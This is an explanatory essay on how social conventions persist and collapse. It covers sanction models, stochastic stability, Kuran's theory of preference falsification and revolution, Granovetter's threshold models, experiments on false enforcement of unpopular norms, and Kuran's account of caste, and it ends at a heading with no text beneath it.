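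Widespread compliance can also make behaviour more sensitive to incentives. Bénabou and Tirole describe a study by Jia and Persson of Chinese couples with a Han father and a minority mother, who by custom registered their children under the father's ethnicity. When the government introduced benefits for minority children, the share of couples who registered the mother's ethnicity rose most where the custom had been strongest. Bénabou and Tirole's model predicts this because each couple that breaks a widely followed norm reduces the stigma for the next. In a population with varied tastes, a small change in incentives may therefore draw more followers away from a nearly universal convention than from a less popular one, even if the convention does not collapse.

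### Deviations that others cannot see clearly

Penalties also depend on whether people can tell who has deviated. Garcia and Wei (2013), in *On Social Sanctions and Beliefs*, consider firms that save money by violating a pollution standard but lose reputation if others think they violate it. When everyone can see who violates the standard, the model works like the penalty example. Full compliance and full violation are both stable, with a tipping point between them.

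The result changes if people rely on imperfect signals. Suppose 90 per cent of violators are accused, but so are 10 per cent of firms that comply. If 99 per cent of firms comply, an accused firm is only about 8 per cent likely to be guilty, so the accusation does little harm. In the units of the penalty example, violating the standard then adds only about 0.26 to a firm's expected loss of reputation. It adds 1.4 when 90 per cent comply and 1.7 when 70 per cent do.

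A violator gains 1, so full compliance can no longer last. Compliance instead settles at about 95 per cent, where there are just enough violators to make accusations believable. It also collapses more easily, because the tipping point rises from about 25 per cent compliance to about 40. Sanctions thus protect a dress code, which everyone can see people break, better than a rule about emissions or tax returns.

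### Counting the mistakes needed to end a convention

None of these theories provides a common measure for comparing the robustness of two conventions. Two papers in the same 1993 issue of *Econometrica* proposed one: *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and *The Evolution of Conventions*, by Young (1993). Both analyse people who repeatedly play a coordination game, in which each player does best by matching the others. Players usually choose the best reply to what they know of past play, and in Young's model they know only part of it. Occasionally a player makes a mistake, which here means any choice against the player's immediate interest, including experiments and lapses of attention.

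A convention's robustness is the smallest number of simultaneous mistakes that would push the group past its tipping point. After fewer mistakes, the group returns to the convention.

In the penalty example, a group of 100 needs 76 mistakes to move from universal conformity to universal deviation but only 26 to move back. If each person makes a mistake with a small probability ε, the chances of these moves are roughly proportional to ε⁷⁶ and ε²⁶. As ε approaches zero, the group spends almost all its time in the state that is harder to leave, which Young calls stochastically stable. Here that state is universal conformity, even though every member would be better off by 1 if nobody conformed.

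Group size greatly affects how long this takes. In the following table, each person has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake on any day, independently of the others, and otherwise chooses the best reply to what the group did the day before.

| Group size | Mistakes needed to end conformity | Average wait | Mistakes needed to restore it | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 years | 2 | 12 days |
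| 10 | 8 | 7,300 years | 3 | 14 days |
| 20 | 16 | 8 billion years | 6 | 3 months |

Independent accidents could plausibly end a convention among five people but not among twenty. But a convention in a large organisation may be less secure than the organisation's size suggests if people mainly answer to those around them. In an office of 100 split into twenty teams of five, each policing only its own members, one team or another would abandon the convention about every three and a half months, though it would usually return to it within a fortnight. According to Young's 2015 review, a single person in a small, close-knit group can sometimes steer everyone towards a new norm, especially a religious leader or village elder who can set a public example. Such people also have the most to lose if they fail, so they may be reluctant to try.

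The same review finds that real norms often fit the pattern these models predict, with long periods of stability and occasional rapid change. But stability can have causes other than sanctions. In the early 1960s, the United States changed its pension rules so that people could retire at any age from 62 to 65 with about the same expected benefits. Retirements still clustered at 65 until well into the 1990s. Young attributes this mostly to people using 65 as a convenient reference point, which requires no penalty for retiring earlier.

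The calculated waits are also very sensitive to the rate of mistakes. If the rate doubles to 20 per cent, the average wait in a group of ten falls from 7,300 years to 35. People who resent a convention may well test it more often than people who are content with it, so counting only mistakes can make an unpopular convention look more secure than it is.

The assumption that people err independently matters even more. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) argues that Young's method can give unrealistic results in games where people might act as a group. Eight of ten colleagues are very unlikely to forget their ties on the same morning, but they could easily agree to leave them at home the next day.

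## Kuran's view: hidden dissent lets a stable order collapse suddenly

We can't count the mistakes needed to end a convention unless we know its tipping point, which may be unknown when people hide their dissent. Kuran built a theory of political revolution on this difficulty in 1989, partly to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even people who had been working for them. As in the sanctions view, people face heavier penalties for deviating when more people conform. But Kuran also specified what people hide, what they lose by hiding it, and how hiding it misleads everyone else.

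### Reputation against integrity

In Kuran's model, a government stands for a social order with the value 0 and an opposition stands for one with the value 1. The leaders of both sides never change their positions. Everyone else has a private preference x between 0 and 1 and chooses a public preference y.

That choice brings two kinds of utility. Reputational utility comes from how others treat a person. It grows with the size of the camp the person joins, because members of a movement give one another company, support and a sense of importance. It equals f(s) for someone who sides with a government supported by a share s of the population, and F(S) for someone who sides with an opposition of share S. A person who publicly takes a middle position gets no reputational utility, since parties tend to treat freethinkers harshly. The utility of integrity is N(1 − |x − y|), which falls as the gap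 between the private and public preference widens.

When people choose which side to support publicly, they don't weigh the benefits of the social order itself, because one person's stance has almost no influence on who rules. Someone who wants a revolution will enjoy its results just as much if they stay at home.

Kuran assumes that joining one of the two camps always beats standing apart with a middling view. If a person expects the opposition's share to be S, the choice is therefore between

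supporting the government: f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

and

supporting the opposition: F(S) + N(x).

In an invented example, each camp gives its members 5 units of reputational utility regardless of its size. The government gives up to 12 more, in proportion to its share of the population, and the opposition gives up to 4 more in the same way. A person also gets 10 units for complete honesty, and this falls steadily to 0 as the gap between their private and public preferences grows to 1.

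Someone with a private preference of 0.8 who expects 20 per cent of people to oppose the government gets 5 + 9.6 + 2 = 16.6 units from supporting it and 5 + 0.8 + 8 = 13.8 from opposing it, so they support it and falsify their preference. If they expected 50 per cent to oppose it, the totals would be 13 and 15, and they would join the opposition. They switch when they expect 37.5 per cent to oppose it.

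Setting the two totals equal gives the private preference of a person who is exactly undecided. In the example it is x(S) = 1.1 − 0.8S, and everyone with a private preference above that value opposes the government. Kuran calls x(S) the threshold function. It slopes downwards because a larger opposition makes dissent more rewarding and loyalty less rewarding, so people with weaker objections to the government join the opposition.

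| Private preference | Expected opposition at which the person switches |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 100% |
| Below 0.3 | Never |

If people expect less than 12.5 per cent to oppose the government, nobody does, however much they hate it. This appears as a flat stretch at the left-hand end of Kuran's graphs.

The economist Gordon Tullock's earlier theory of revolution also assumed that people weigh only their personal gains and losses, but it gave them no utility from integrity. Under that assumption, everyone in the example would switch together at 75 per cent, including people who detested the opposition's programme. Utility from integrity gives people different thresholds, so the government's bitterest opponents leave it first and its sincere supporters leave last or not at all.

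### When expectations come true

The number of people above the threshold depends on how private preferences are distributed. If g(x) is the share of people whose private preference is greater than x, and people expect an opposition of share Sᵉ, the actual opposition is

S = g(x(Sᵉ)).

The society is in equilibrium when S equals Sᵉ, because people then see as much opposition as they expected and have no reason to change sides. In equilibrium, everyone can publicly support the government even if everyone privately wants some form of change.

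Kuran weights people by their influence when adding up these shares. A lieutenant in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region, so a small but well-placed minority can cause a revolution.

The article's first graph shows a society whose only equilibrium is zero opposition. If its members came to expect 70 per cent to oppose the government, only the 20 per cent with private preferences above 0.5 would do so. People would then lower their expectations, fewer would dissent, and the opposition would shrink to nothing.

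Next, private preferences move towards the opposition, perhaps because of an economic downturn or because television has shown people how other countries are governed. This creates two further equilibria, at 0.5 and 0.8. The equilibrium at 0.5 is the tipping point, above which the opposition grows to 80 per cent.

The opposition then becomes better at rewarding its supporters, for instance with money from abroad. This shifts the threshold function to the left, and the equilibria are now at 0, 0.2 and 1. If people expected just over 20 per cent of the population to side with the opposition, everyone would eventually do so.

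Kuran defines a revolution as a sudden shift of more than 0.5 in the weighted share, so a move from 0 to 0.8 or from 0 to 1 would qualify. Yet as long as nothing disturbs the equilibrium at zero, an observer sees a population that unanimously supports its government both before and after these changes.

### Revolutionary potential

Kuran proposed a measure of the difference that the observer misses. Let L be the opposition's share in the current equilibrium, H its share in the alternative stable equilibrium, T the tipping point between them, and D the largest shift that is possible. Revolutionary potential is

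S* = [(H − L) − (T − L)] / D.

The first bracket is the size of the change a revolution would bring, and the second is the jump in expected opposition needed to start one. When there is only one equilibrium, both are zero.

| Equilibria | Size of the change | Jump needed | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0, 0.2 and 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

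For a society that starts with no visible opposition, the measure equals H − T, which is how much dissent would grow by itself after passing the tipping point. This combines how large a revolution would be with how easy it would be to start, so very different situations can get the same score. The office with the milder manager, where up to 80 of 100 employees would stop wearing ties after one forgot, scores almost 0.8. Kuran's third society scores about the same, although a revolution there would start only if people expected a fifth of the population to join the opposition.

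The tipping point alone is a better guide to fragility. By that standard, none of these three societies is very fragile, since even the last would survive if an opposition suddenly appeared with 15 per cent of the population behind it. Kuran's verbal argument that a slight surge in the opposition can bring down a government applies only when the tipping point is much closer to zero.

### What can start a collapse and what cannot

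A jump in expectations can start a revolution only if the society has a tipping point. The first society has none, so no jump would be large enough. In the third society, if something convinces people that more than 20 per cent of them support the opposition, those with private preferences near 1 speak out first, then those with slightly weaker objections, and so on until nobody supports the government.

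A change in rewards can also start a collapse. If the opposition in the third society became even better at rewarding its supporters, or the government became worse at rewarding its own, the equilibrium at zero would eventually disappear, and dissent would grow without any prior change in expectations.

Private discontent, by contrast, can grow without increasing public opposition. Kuran considers a further shift in private preferences that leaves 20 per cent of the population with a preference of exactly 1, as far from the government's position as possible. The tipping point falls from 0.2 to 0.15, but zero remains an equilibrium and public opposition stays there, because each of these people would lose more in reputation by speaking out alone than they would gain in integrity. Kuran quotes a Russian revolutionary journal to the same effect: "No village has ever revolted merely because it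 was hungry."

Kuran argues that two popular theories of revolution rest on a fallacy of composition. Marxists traced revolutions to changes in how people produce and exchange goods, and theorists of relative deprivation traced them to the gap between what people expect and what they get. Both assumed that a group would act once enough of its members were discontented. But widespread discontent doesn't guarantee collective action when each person's choice depends on everyone else's.

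The earlier example illustrates how discontent and rewards work together. Private preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in a divided country and from 0.5 to 1 in a discontented one, where the opposition would win a secret ballot overwhelmingly. With the original rewards, zero is the only equilibrium in the divided country, while the discontented country has a tipping point at 33 per cent. Even if everybody's private preference were 1, a person who expected no one else to dissent would keep quiet, because loyalty would bring 17 units and opposition 15.

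Now suppose the government's power to reward loyalty gradually declines. The left-hand column of the table shows the reward the government adds to the basic 5 units when everyone supports it. This added reward was 12 at the start.

| Government's extra reward | Tipping point in the discontented country | Visible dissent there | Visible dissent in the divided country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 33% | None | None |
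| 11 | 20% | None | None |
| 10.5 | 11% | None | None |
| 10.1 | 2% | None | None |
| 9.9 | None left | Grows to 100% | Grows to 2% |

The last step, though tiny, matters because the people who hate the government most value honesty at 10 units. Once the reward for loyalty falls below that, they speak out even if they expect to be alone. In the discontented country, about 1 per cent speak out at first, then 2 per cent, then 4, and within a few more rounds everyone does. In the divided country, the same people speak out, but too few others are nearly ready to join them. Kuran describes a similar case, in which a dramatic shift in rewards produces an opposition of only 5 per cent because most people do not want what the opposition offers.

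Discontent thus determines how far a collapse goes, even if it cannot begin one. That inability depends on the flat stretch in the threshold function, where a lone dissenter does better by staying silent than by being honest. If the government's extra reward were 9, the divided country would settle at about 14 per cent visible dissent. Growing private discontent could then increase open dissent on its own. By the time nobody had a private preference below 0.25, half the population would be openly opposed. That government would see its support falling and have time to respond, whereas a government strong enough to silence its bitterest enemies gets no such warning.

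Opposition leaders can try to change all three factors. They can try to convince people that the government has little real support, persuade them that they would be better off under a different order, or make joining more attractive through anything from social events to intimidation. Kuran compares the first task to launching a product. An entrepreneur must suspect that demand exists but learns how much only as sales come in, and a leader similarly discovers the extent of hidden dissent during the revolution. Ordinary people could find out earlier by polling one another, but a poll takes time and money, and most of the benefit would go to others.

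### Ten people and one threshold

Kuran gave a much simpler version in a 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Instead of curves, it lists the thresholds of ten people, each making up 10 per cent of society. A person's threshold is the size the opposition must reach before the penalties they expect for joining it become easier to bear than the discomfort of continuing to pretend.

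Suppose the ten thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person opposes the government regardless of what others do, so the opposition stands at 10 per cent. It grows no further because everyone else's threshold is at least 20 per cent.

Then the second person has an unpleasant encounter at a government ministry, and their threshold falls from 20 to 10. They join the opposition, which grows to 20 per cent. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in opposition. The tenth stays with the government, which they would support even if no one else did.

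The second society differs only in the third person's threshold, which is 30 instead of 20. The second person has the same bad day at the ministry and joins the opposition. But the opposition stops growing at 20 per cent, because nobody else will join until it reaches 30.

| | Thresholds after the second person's falls | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 90% |
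| Second society | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 20% |

An observer who had watched both societies for years would have seen one dissident and nine loyal citizens in each. The second person is about to change the course of events in one society, but interviewing them would not have helped because that person is the same in both. The outcome depends on the third person, who has done nothing unusual and may not know their own threshold until they reach it.

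The average threshold is no better a guide. In the society that collapses, it is 46 per cent after the visit to the ministry. If eight of the ten people had thresholds of 20, with one at 0 and one at 100, the average would be only 26 per cent, yet the opposition would remain at 10 per cent and the society would look as calm as the others. It would be easier to tip, however, because a fall of ten points in any one of the eight thresholds would lead the other seven to join the opposition.

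In the ten-person society, one person's private resentment sets off a revolution, which the 1989 model had seemed to rule out. In that model, all the ordinary citizens have the same reputation and integrity functions, and even those who most dislike the government would lose more than they gained by dissenting alone. In the ten-person society, someone already dissents openly, and another person is so close to joining that a small grievance is enough. Kuran gives both accounts in the 1989 article, writing in one place that discontent cannot precipitate a revolution by itself and in another that a minor event eventually brings a few individuals to their boiling point. The two are consistent if the event also changes what those individuals expect of others or what they stand to lose. Otherwise the second account requires people to differ in more than their private preferences.

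### What Granovetter had shown and what Kuran added

The ten-person example uses the same arithmetic as Granovetter's riot, in which replacing one person among a hundred reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) traces Kuran's explanation of the 1989 uprisings to Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling was working on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, and Granovetter said he had adapted the idea of a threshold from Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods. Neither appears in the reference list of Kuran's 1989 article. Kuran seems to have developed his threshold function from his own earlier models of how people choose what to say in public.

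Granovetter had also shown that sensitivity to small changes doesn't require a contrived list of thresholds. Suppose that the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If they are tightly bunched, few people have a threshold low enough to start or join early, and the riot stays small. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the number of rioters rises gradually to about six. Beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100. Enough people now have low thresholds for the riot to reach the size at which most others join, even though the average person is no more willing to riot than before.

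Friendships can have a similar effect. A person with a threshold of 50 per cent who counts everyone equally won't join a crowd in which 48 out of 100 people are rioting. But if they count friends twice, and 15 of their 20 friends are rioting, they respond as if 63 people out of 120 were rioting, or 52.5 per cent, and join. In Granovetter's simulations, adding friendships to the crowd in which everyone riots usually left a single rioter, because the original chain of thresholds had no gaps and almost any disturbance created a gap.

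Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. In an example close to Kuran's subject, he cited the sociologist David Matza, who had interviewed delinquent boys. Most of them did not think it right to commit crimes, or even particularly want to, but could not admit this without losing status. Their thresholds for stealing a car were low because reluctance would get them called cowards. Granovetter pointed out that nobody could have learned this from the thresholds alone.

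Kuran derives each person's threshold, which Granovetter's model takes as given, from a private preference, a desire for integrity and the rewards that each side offers. He can therefore ask how public behaviour responds when only one of these changes, and he finds that private opinion can move a long way while public opinion stays still. His account also explains why thresholds should be especially hard to observe where they matter most, since the penalties that raise a person's threshold also give that person a reason to conceal it.

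Granovetter was more hopeful about measurement. The order in which members of a group adopted an innovation indicates their thresholds, and a researcher can try to predict the thresholds in another group from characteristics such as age and education. David Dozier tested this method on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. He found that its forecasts were worse than those of ordinary methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more. As Granovetter cautioned, though, Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the events they were supposed to predict. Under a repressive government, there may also be no earlier wave of open dissent from which to learn anyone's threshold.

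Even perfect knowledge of a population's thresholds might not be enough to predict an uprising. Suppose a city's thresholds are spread as evenly as in Granovetter's riot, and 100 residents gather at random. If the crowd matched the city exactly, everyone would riot. But 37 per cent of random crowds contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so no one starts, and in about another 14 per cent one person starts but nobody is ready to follow. More than half of random crowds therefore produce at most one rioter. Sunstein (2019) makes a related point about revolutions in *#MeToo As A Revolutionary Cascade*: even if someone could observe people's hidden preferences and thresholds, it would still be practically impossible to predict who will interact with whom.

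### Who moves first

Kuran's derivation assumes that everyone shares the same reputation and integrity functions, so private preferences alone determine the order in which people join the opposition, and the most extreme opponents always go first. Michaeli and Spiro (2017), in *The dynamics of revolutions*, object that this describes the Iranian revolution but not the Egyptian uprising of the Arab Spring or many of the anti-communist revolutions, which moderate opponents began.

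The objection counts against the 1989 model more than against the idea of hidden dissent. A moderate who cannot bear to lie, or who has little to lose because of age or fame, may have a lower threshold than a radical with a family to protect. The ten-person example allows for this, since it lists thresholds without their causes. But allowing for it gives up some of the precision that Kuran gained over Granovetter. If boldness varies as much as opinion does, even a survey that people answered honestly about their private preferences would not reveal the tipping point.

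### Persistence and collapse from the same cause

Kuran's theory explains both why an unpopular order persists and why it can collapse suddenly. Bikhchandani and colleagues described only the first half when they listed him among those who explain rigid conformity. His 1987 article connected preference falsification with the continuity of policies. People who hide their dissent help keep in place an order they dislike, with long-run effects on what the next generation believes. His 1989 article is at least as much about sudden collapse. The government's apparent majority includes many people who would leave it if others did, and they can leave quickly because they do not have to change their minds first.

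Sanctions can therefore make an order robust or fragile in Kuran's model, depending on the tipping point. In the second society, with the equilibrium at 0.5, the government could survive the open defection of 40 per cent of the population. In the discontented country shortly before its collapse, the tipping point is 2 per cent, and a well-attended demonstration could bring down the government. The penalties for dissent in such a country differ only slightly from those in one that has already begun to fall apart. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) uses computer simulations to test Kuran's model as an explanation of why such cascades are possible but rare. It treats institutions of all kinds, from political regimes to financial arrangements, as stabilised sets of expectations.

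Kuran hoped that better surveys might one day track revolutionary potential, but noted that publishing the results would alter them. An announcement that the potential was high might start a revolution by convincing people that others were ready to revolt, or it might prompt the government to prevent one. By contrast, a report that a village's new seed is worse than the old one doesn't change the quality of the seed.

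The new order that follows a revolution rests on falsified preferences too. As the opposition grows, people who privately prefer the old government join it, and Kuran argues that revolutionary leaders therefore have reason to suspect their own supporters. He uses this to explain why such leaders so often turn to repression and indoctrination after they win. However, his third society suggests that a counter-revolution would be harder than the original revolution. With the tipping point still at 20 per cent, the old order returns only if people expect more than 80 per cent of the population to go back to it, and the potential for a reversal is 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the original revolution. The new order is this secure only while the rewards and penalties stay the same. If the new leaders relaxed them, the tipping point would move, and the leaders would be no more able to see it than their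 predecessors were.

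## How hidden dissent keeps an unpopular convention in place

An unpopular convention kept in place by hidden dissent can last for generations before it collapses, because each person who hides their dissent adds to the pressure on others to do the same. Suppose the 100 members of a club vote by show of hands on whether to keep an old rule. Thirty like the rule and 70 want to abolish it. Anyone who votes against the rule loses 0.1 units of goodwill for each vote in its favor, and each of the 70 opponents values voting honestly at 4 units.

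An opponent who expects everyone else to support the rule would lose 9.9 units by voting against it, so all 70 opponents raise their hands for it along with the 30 members who like it. Those 30 members account for 3 of the 9.9 units, and fellow opponents account for the other 6.9. If all 70 opponents voted honestly, each would lose 3 units and the rule would fall. But at least 61 of them would have to vote against it together for honesty to be worthwhile.

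Preference falsification goes further than self-censorship, in which people only withhold their opinion. If the opponents stayed at home, any one of them who turned up would face just 30 votes for the rule and could risk opposing it. Because they attend and raise their hands for it, they make up most of the majority that intimidates them.

The members also don't have to be wrong about one another. All 100 might know that 70 of them dislike the rule and still expect a unanimous vote in its favour. Pluralistic ignorance is a shared mistake in which most people privately reject a norm but think that most others accept it. *The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) cites two examples. Prentice and Miller found that college students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students to be, and O'Gorman found that white Americans in the late 1960s greatly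 overestimated other whites' support for segregation. Preference falsification can cause such mistakes because people judge others by what they show, and the mistakes then give people another reason to keep quiet.

### Collective conservatism and the secret ballot

Kuran uses the term "collective conservatism" for the survival of policies that people would reject in a secret ballot. He proposed a measure of it in *Preference Falsification, Policy Continuity and Collective Conservatism* (1987). The club is an extreme case, since its members vote 100 to 0 to keep the rule in an open vote but would vote 70 to 30 to abolish it in a secret one.

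A group may not adopt secret voting, even though it seems an obvious remedy. Kuran's *Chameleon voters and public choice* (1987) examines why, using a model of open voting in which a policy with few private supporters can win strong public support. In the club, one obstacle is that a motion to vote secretly might itself need a show of hands, and members who backed it would invite suspicion that they had something to hide.

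Countries with secret ballots can have collective conservatism too. If opposing a policy could damage a politician's reputation, every serious candidate may support it, which leaves voters no way to reject it. Voters also choose between parties with positions on many issues, so a party that opposes a reform may win for other reasons and treat its victory as a vote against the reform.

In his New Republic review of Kuran's 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls secret ballots a mixed blessing. He points out that James Madison closed the American Constitutional Convention to the public so that delegates could speak freely, but he also thinks public scrutiny of people's judgements is sometimes valuable.

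### Why people punish dissent they agree with

In the club, voting for the rule automatically penalises its opponents. Where somebody has to do the punishing, people who privately agree with the dissenter sometimes do it, even though they seem to have the least reason to. The Soviet Writers' Union voted unanimously to denounce Boris Pasternak over *Doctor Zhivago*, although, according to Sunstein's review, its members widely admired both him and the novel.

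Centola and colleagues suggest that people who comply under pressure worry that others will notice they are insincere. Sincere supporters of a norm tend to despise those who follow it only for approval. Criticising a dissenter is an easy way to look sincere, but it also adds to the pressure that made the critic comply.

To find out whether a few sincere believers could set off this process, they simulated 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. Five people believed in a norm and always followed it. The other 995 opposed it, with convictions ranging in strength from just above 0 to 0.38. Opponents complied if the share of their neighbours pressing for compliance, minus the share pressing against it, exceeded the strength of their conviction. Pressing others to comply took extra effort, so opponents did so only if the difference exceeded their conviction by 0.125, equivalent to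 one more neighbour. At the start, everyone acted on their beliefs and nobody pressured anyone.

The norm did not spread when the five believers were scattered at random, but nearly everyone ended up following and enforcing it when the believers lived side by side. An opponent next to three believers faces pressure from three of eight neighbours, or 0.375. This is enough to turn anyone with a conviction below 0.25, about two thirds of the opponents, into an enforcer. The new enforcers then put pressure on people further away, and eventually the believers can stop because the opponents enforce the norm themselves. Adding an equal number of opponents with unshakeable convictions did not prevent this.

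The norm spread because people judged its support by their immediate neighbours. When everyone could observe everyone else, believers had little effect until they made up about a third of the population. Replacing more than a tenth of local ties with random ones also stopped the norm from spreading. But once everybody was enforcing the norm, it could sustain itself in a fully connected population with no believers at all. Wider contacts can therefore prevent an unpopular norm from taking hold, but may not be enough to remove one that is already established.

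### Wine, nonsense and sincerity

The simulation assumes that people who comply with a convention under pressure will also enforce it. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) reports laboratory tests of this assumption. In the first experiment, students rated three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Samples A and B were identical, and C was the same wine with vinegar added. Before rating them, each student saw ratings from four other tasters, all invented by the researchers. All four praised A and rated B far lower, mostly below even C. After the student's turn, a fifth invented taster gave A and B the same top mark.

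Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated B below A, 13 rated them equally and 11 preferred B. The students then graded one another's tasting ability, half of them publicly and half anonymously. Those who had sided with the majority on the wines graded the dissenter below the majority in public, but above it when anonymous. Those who had not graded the dissenter higher in both cases.

Some of the 27 may honestly have preferred A, since people who tasted the wines alone also disagreed about which of the identical samples was better. But an honest preference should have affected the anonymous grades as much as the public ones. In a pilot with 18 students, the invented tasters praised the vinegary wine and condemned an untainted one, but the students rejected their verdict. This mild pressure apparently worked only on people who had some doubt about their own judgement.

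The second experiment used a passage from an article that the physicist Alan Sokal had deliberately made unintelligible to expose journals that would publish it. The researchers attributed it to a fictitious Harvard professor. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, the 16 students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56. The 60 who rated it publicly, after seeing four favourable ratings, gave it 2.73. When these 60 graded one another, those who had praised the text gave the lone critic lower grades than the others in public, but about the same grades in private.

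In a third experiment, 45 students guessed the private opinion of someone who had publicly praised the same text. When this person had also rated a fellow admirer's competence 8 out of 10 and a critic's only 3, the students guessed a private rating of the text of 7.73 on average. When the person had rated both 5, the average guess was 6.31. Criticising dissenters thus made praise look more sincere, even though the students had read the text and could have suspected a pretence.

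In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan dispute the claim that people find enforcers more sincere than bystanders. The students in these experiments were also strangers to one another, and they sacrificed nothing by enforcing. Willer and colleagues expect less false enforcement where it requires sacrifice, but more in groups whose approval people depend on.

False enforcement changes what people learn from a dissenter. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, a child laughs at the naked emperor and the pretence ends. That can happen if people only imagine that others would punish dissent, because the first dissenter to go unpunished reveals the mistake. If the crowd turns on the child instead, everyone's fears prove justified. Willer and colleagues therefore expect norms with false enforcement to be more stable than herds or norms that rest on pluralistic ignorance alone. Their stability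 still depends on the audience, because people who punish dissenters to gain approval have no reason to continue once it brings them disapproval.

### What the next generation inherits

People who hide a preference usually have to misstate what they know as well. A club member who pretends to like the rule needs to give reasons for liking it and keep quiet about any harm it has done. Kuran calls this knowledge falsification. As more people do it, arguments for the convention circulate freely while arguments against it become hard to find.

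Older members may remember the objections, but newcomers hear only what their elders feel safe telling them. A generation raised this way may support the convention sincerely, without being pressured. Sunstein's review describes how thoughts that are "unthinkable", because people condemn anyone who expresses them, can eventually become "unthought". The economist Eric Rasmusen, in *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (1996), credits these categories to the scholar Mohammed Arkoun.

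Kuran expects the effect to be strongest where people learn mostly from others rather than from experience, where no dissenters keep voicing the objections, and where few outside ideas arrive. Office workers can tell that ties are uncomfortable by wearing them, but people may need a public debate to discover that a hereditary ranking is unjust or that other societies manage without one.

### Kuran's account of caste

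Kuran's main example of this process is India's caste system, in which birth determines a person's rank and, traditionally, their occupation. He wanted to explain why people in the lowest castes had been among its most committed supporters, even though they had the most to gain from abolishing it.

Akerlof had already argued that nobody could leave the caste system on their own. A firm that gave a Dalit a job customarily reserved for a higher caste would lose customers, and the new employee would also be punished. Kuran added that people risked punishment for criticising caste as well as for breaking its rules, which kept its opponents from finding one another. A group of them could in principle have founded a colony without castes, but each potential member feared ostracism and waited for the project to look likely to succeed, so it never began. Even the lowest castes punished their own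 nonconformists, so in Kuran's view the system did not need a conspiracy from above.

The doctrine of karma, which holds that conduct in one life determines rank in the next, also presented low status as deserved and obedience as the way to rise. Kuran accepted evidence that low-ranked Indians confided doubts about karma to close friends, but he thought many others had come to believe in it. Open questioning spread in the nineteenth century, as more Indians encountered egalitarian movements from Europe.

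Critics question both the evidence for this account and its picture of caste. Rasmusen complained that Kuran's historical chapters make little use of his formal model, and suggested adding numerical examples. Without measurements, it is hard to tell how much obedience came from belief and how much from fear. The psychologists Jogdand, Khan and Mishra similarly object that a 2014 study of caste by Cotterill and colleagues took the behaviour of lower castes for granted and did not examine whether castes differ in their belief in karma. Testing Kuran's claim about sincere support would require the same comparison between castes.

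Other scholars doubt that caste is mainly an ancient religious order. The historian Nicholas Dirks argued that colonial scholarship and administration helped fix it as a single system across India. In *The Modernity of Caste and the Market Economy*, Mosse argues that scholars and policymakers have treated caste as a matter of religion and politics and given too little attention to its economic effects. The more caste affects people's economic prospects today, the less its survival has to depend on inherited beliefs. Hoff and Pandey (2026) take another approach in *Caste in Stone*, applying the economics of identity, in which people's sense of who they are influences what they want.

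Sunstein objected to the idea that private preferences are simply "true" and public ones "false". Families, neighbours and public debate shape what people want in private, and some people say in public what they believe on reflection to be right. A secret ballot among people brought up to believe in karma would record their sincere opinions, but those opinions might still result from earlier pressure.

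### A model of lost judgement

Galindo-Silva (2026), in *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment*, develops a formal model of how pressure can stop people from forming their own opinions. To remain able to judge a routine, people have to question it even while it seems to work. Observers can't tell whether a questioner is conscientious or hostile. Let J be the share of the group who keep up their own judgement and ν the rate at which hostile outsiders ask similar questions. In the simplest version, the probability that a given questioner is hostile is

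ν / (ν + J).

If ν is 0.1, this probability is 11 per cent when 80 per cent of the group maintain independent judgement, but 67 per cent when only 5 per cent do. Observers withdraw cooperation from people they suspect, so people who question lose little cooperation where questioning is common but a lot where it is rare. Under some conditions, the same group can therefore settle into either a questioning culture or a "conformity trap", in which few people maintain any independent judgement.

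When circumstances change and the routine fails, people who have kept up their judgement must decide whether to act on it. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 have kept up their judgement. Forty-five of them would abandon the routine if nobody held it against them, but only 15 do. Protecting dissenters from any loss of reputation would immediately free the other 30 to act. But if only five people had kept up their judgement, the same protection could free no more than five.

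Rebuilding judgement takes longer because only some people reconsider their habits, or give way to newcomers, in each period. In Galindo-Silva's worked example, 5 per cent do. If 5 per cent of the group thought independently at the start, and everyone who reconsidered joined them, they would still need 13 periods to become a majority. The model can also have two thresholds for J. Below the lower one, the group cannot recover without intervention, and above the higher one, it is certain to recover. Between them, recovery depends on whether people expect it.

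Galindo-Silva uses this to explain why political passivity can outlast the regime that caused it, citing a study by Lichter and colleagues. The study found that East Germans exposed to denser secret-police surveillance were still less active in civic life decades after reunification. Lasting distrust could also explain this finding, so it is not specific evidence for the model's mechanism.

The model also assumes that people cannot easily keep exercising their own judgement in private. If they could do so without extra effort, the trap in the worked example would disappear, leaving only a culture in which about 84 per cent think independently. Galindo-Silva justifies the assumption by arguing that testing a routine usually requires information that other people hold. But Kuran's low-caste doubters confided in close friends, which suggests that private criticism can sometimes survive.

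### When there is little dissent left to hide

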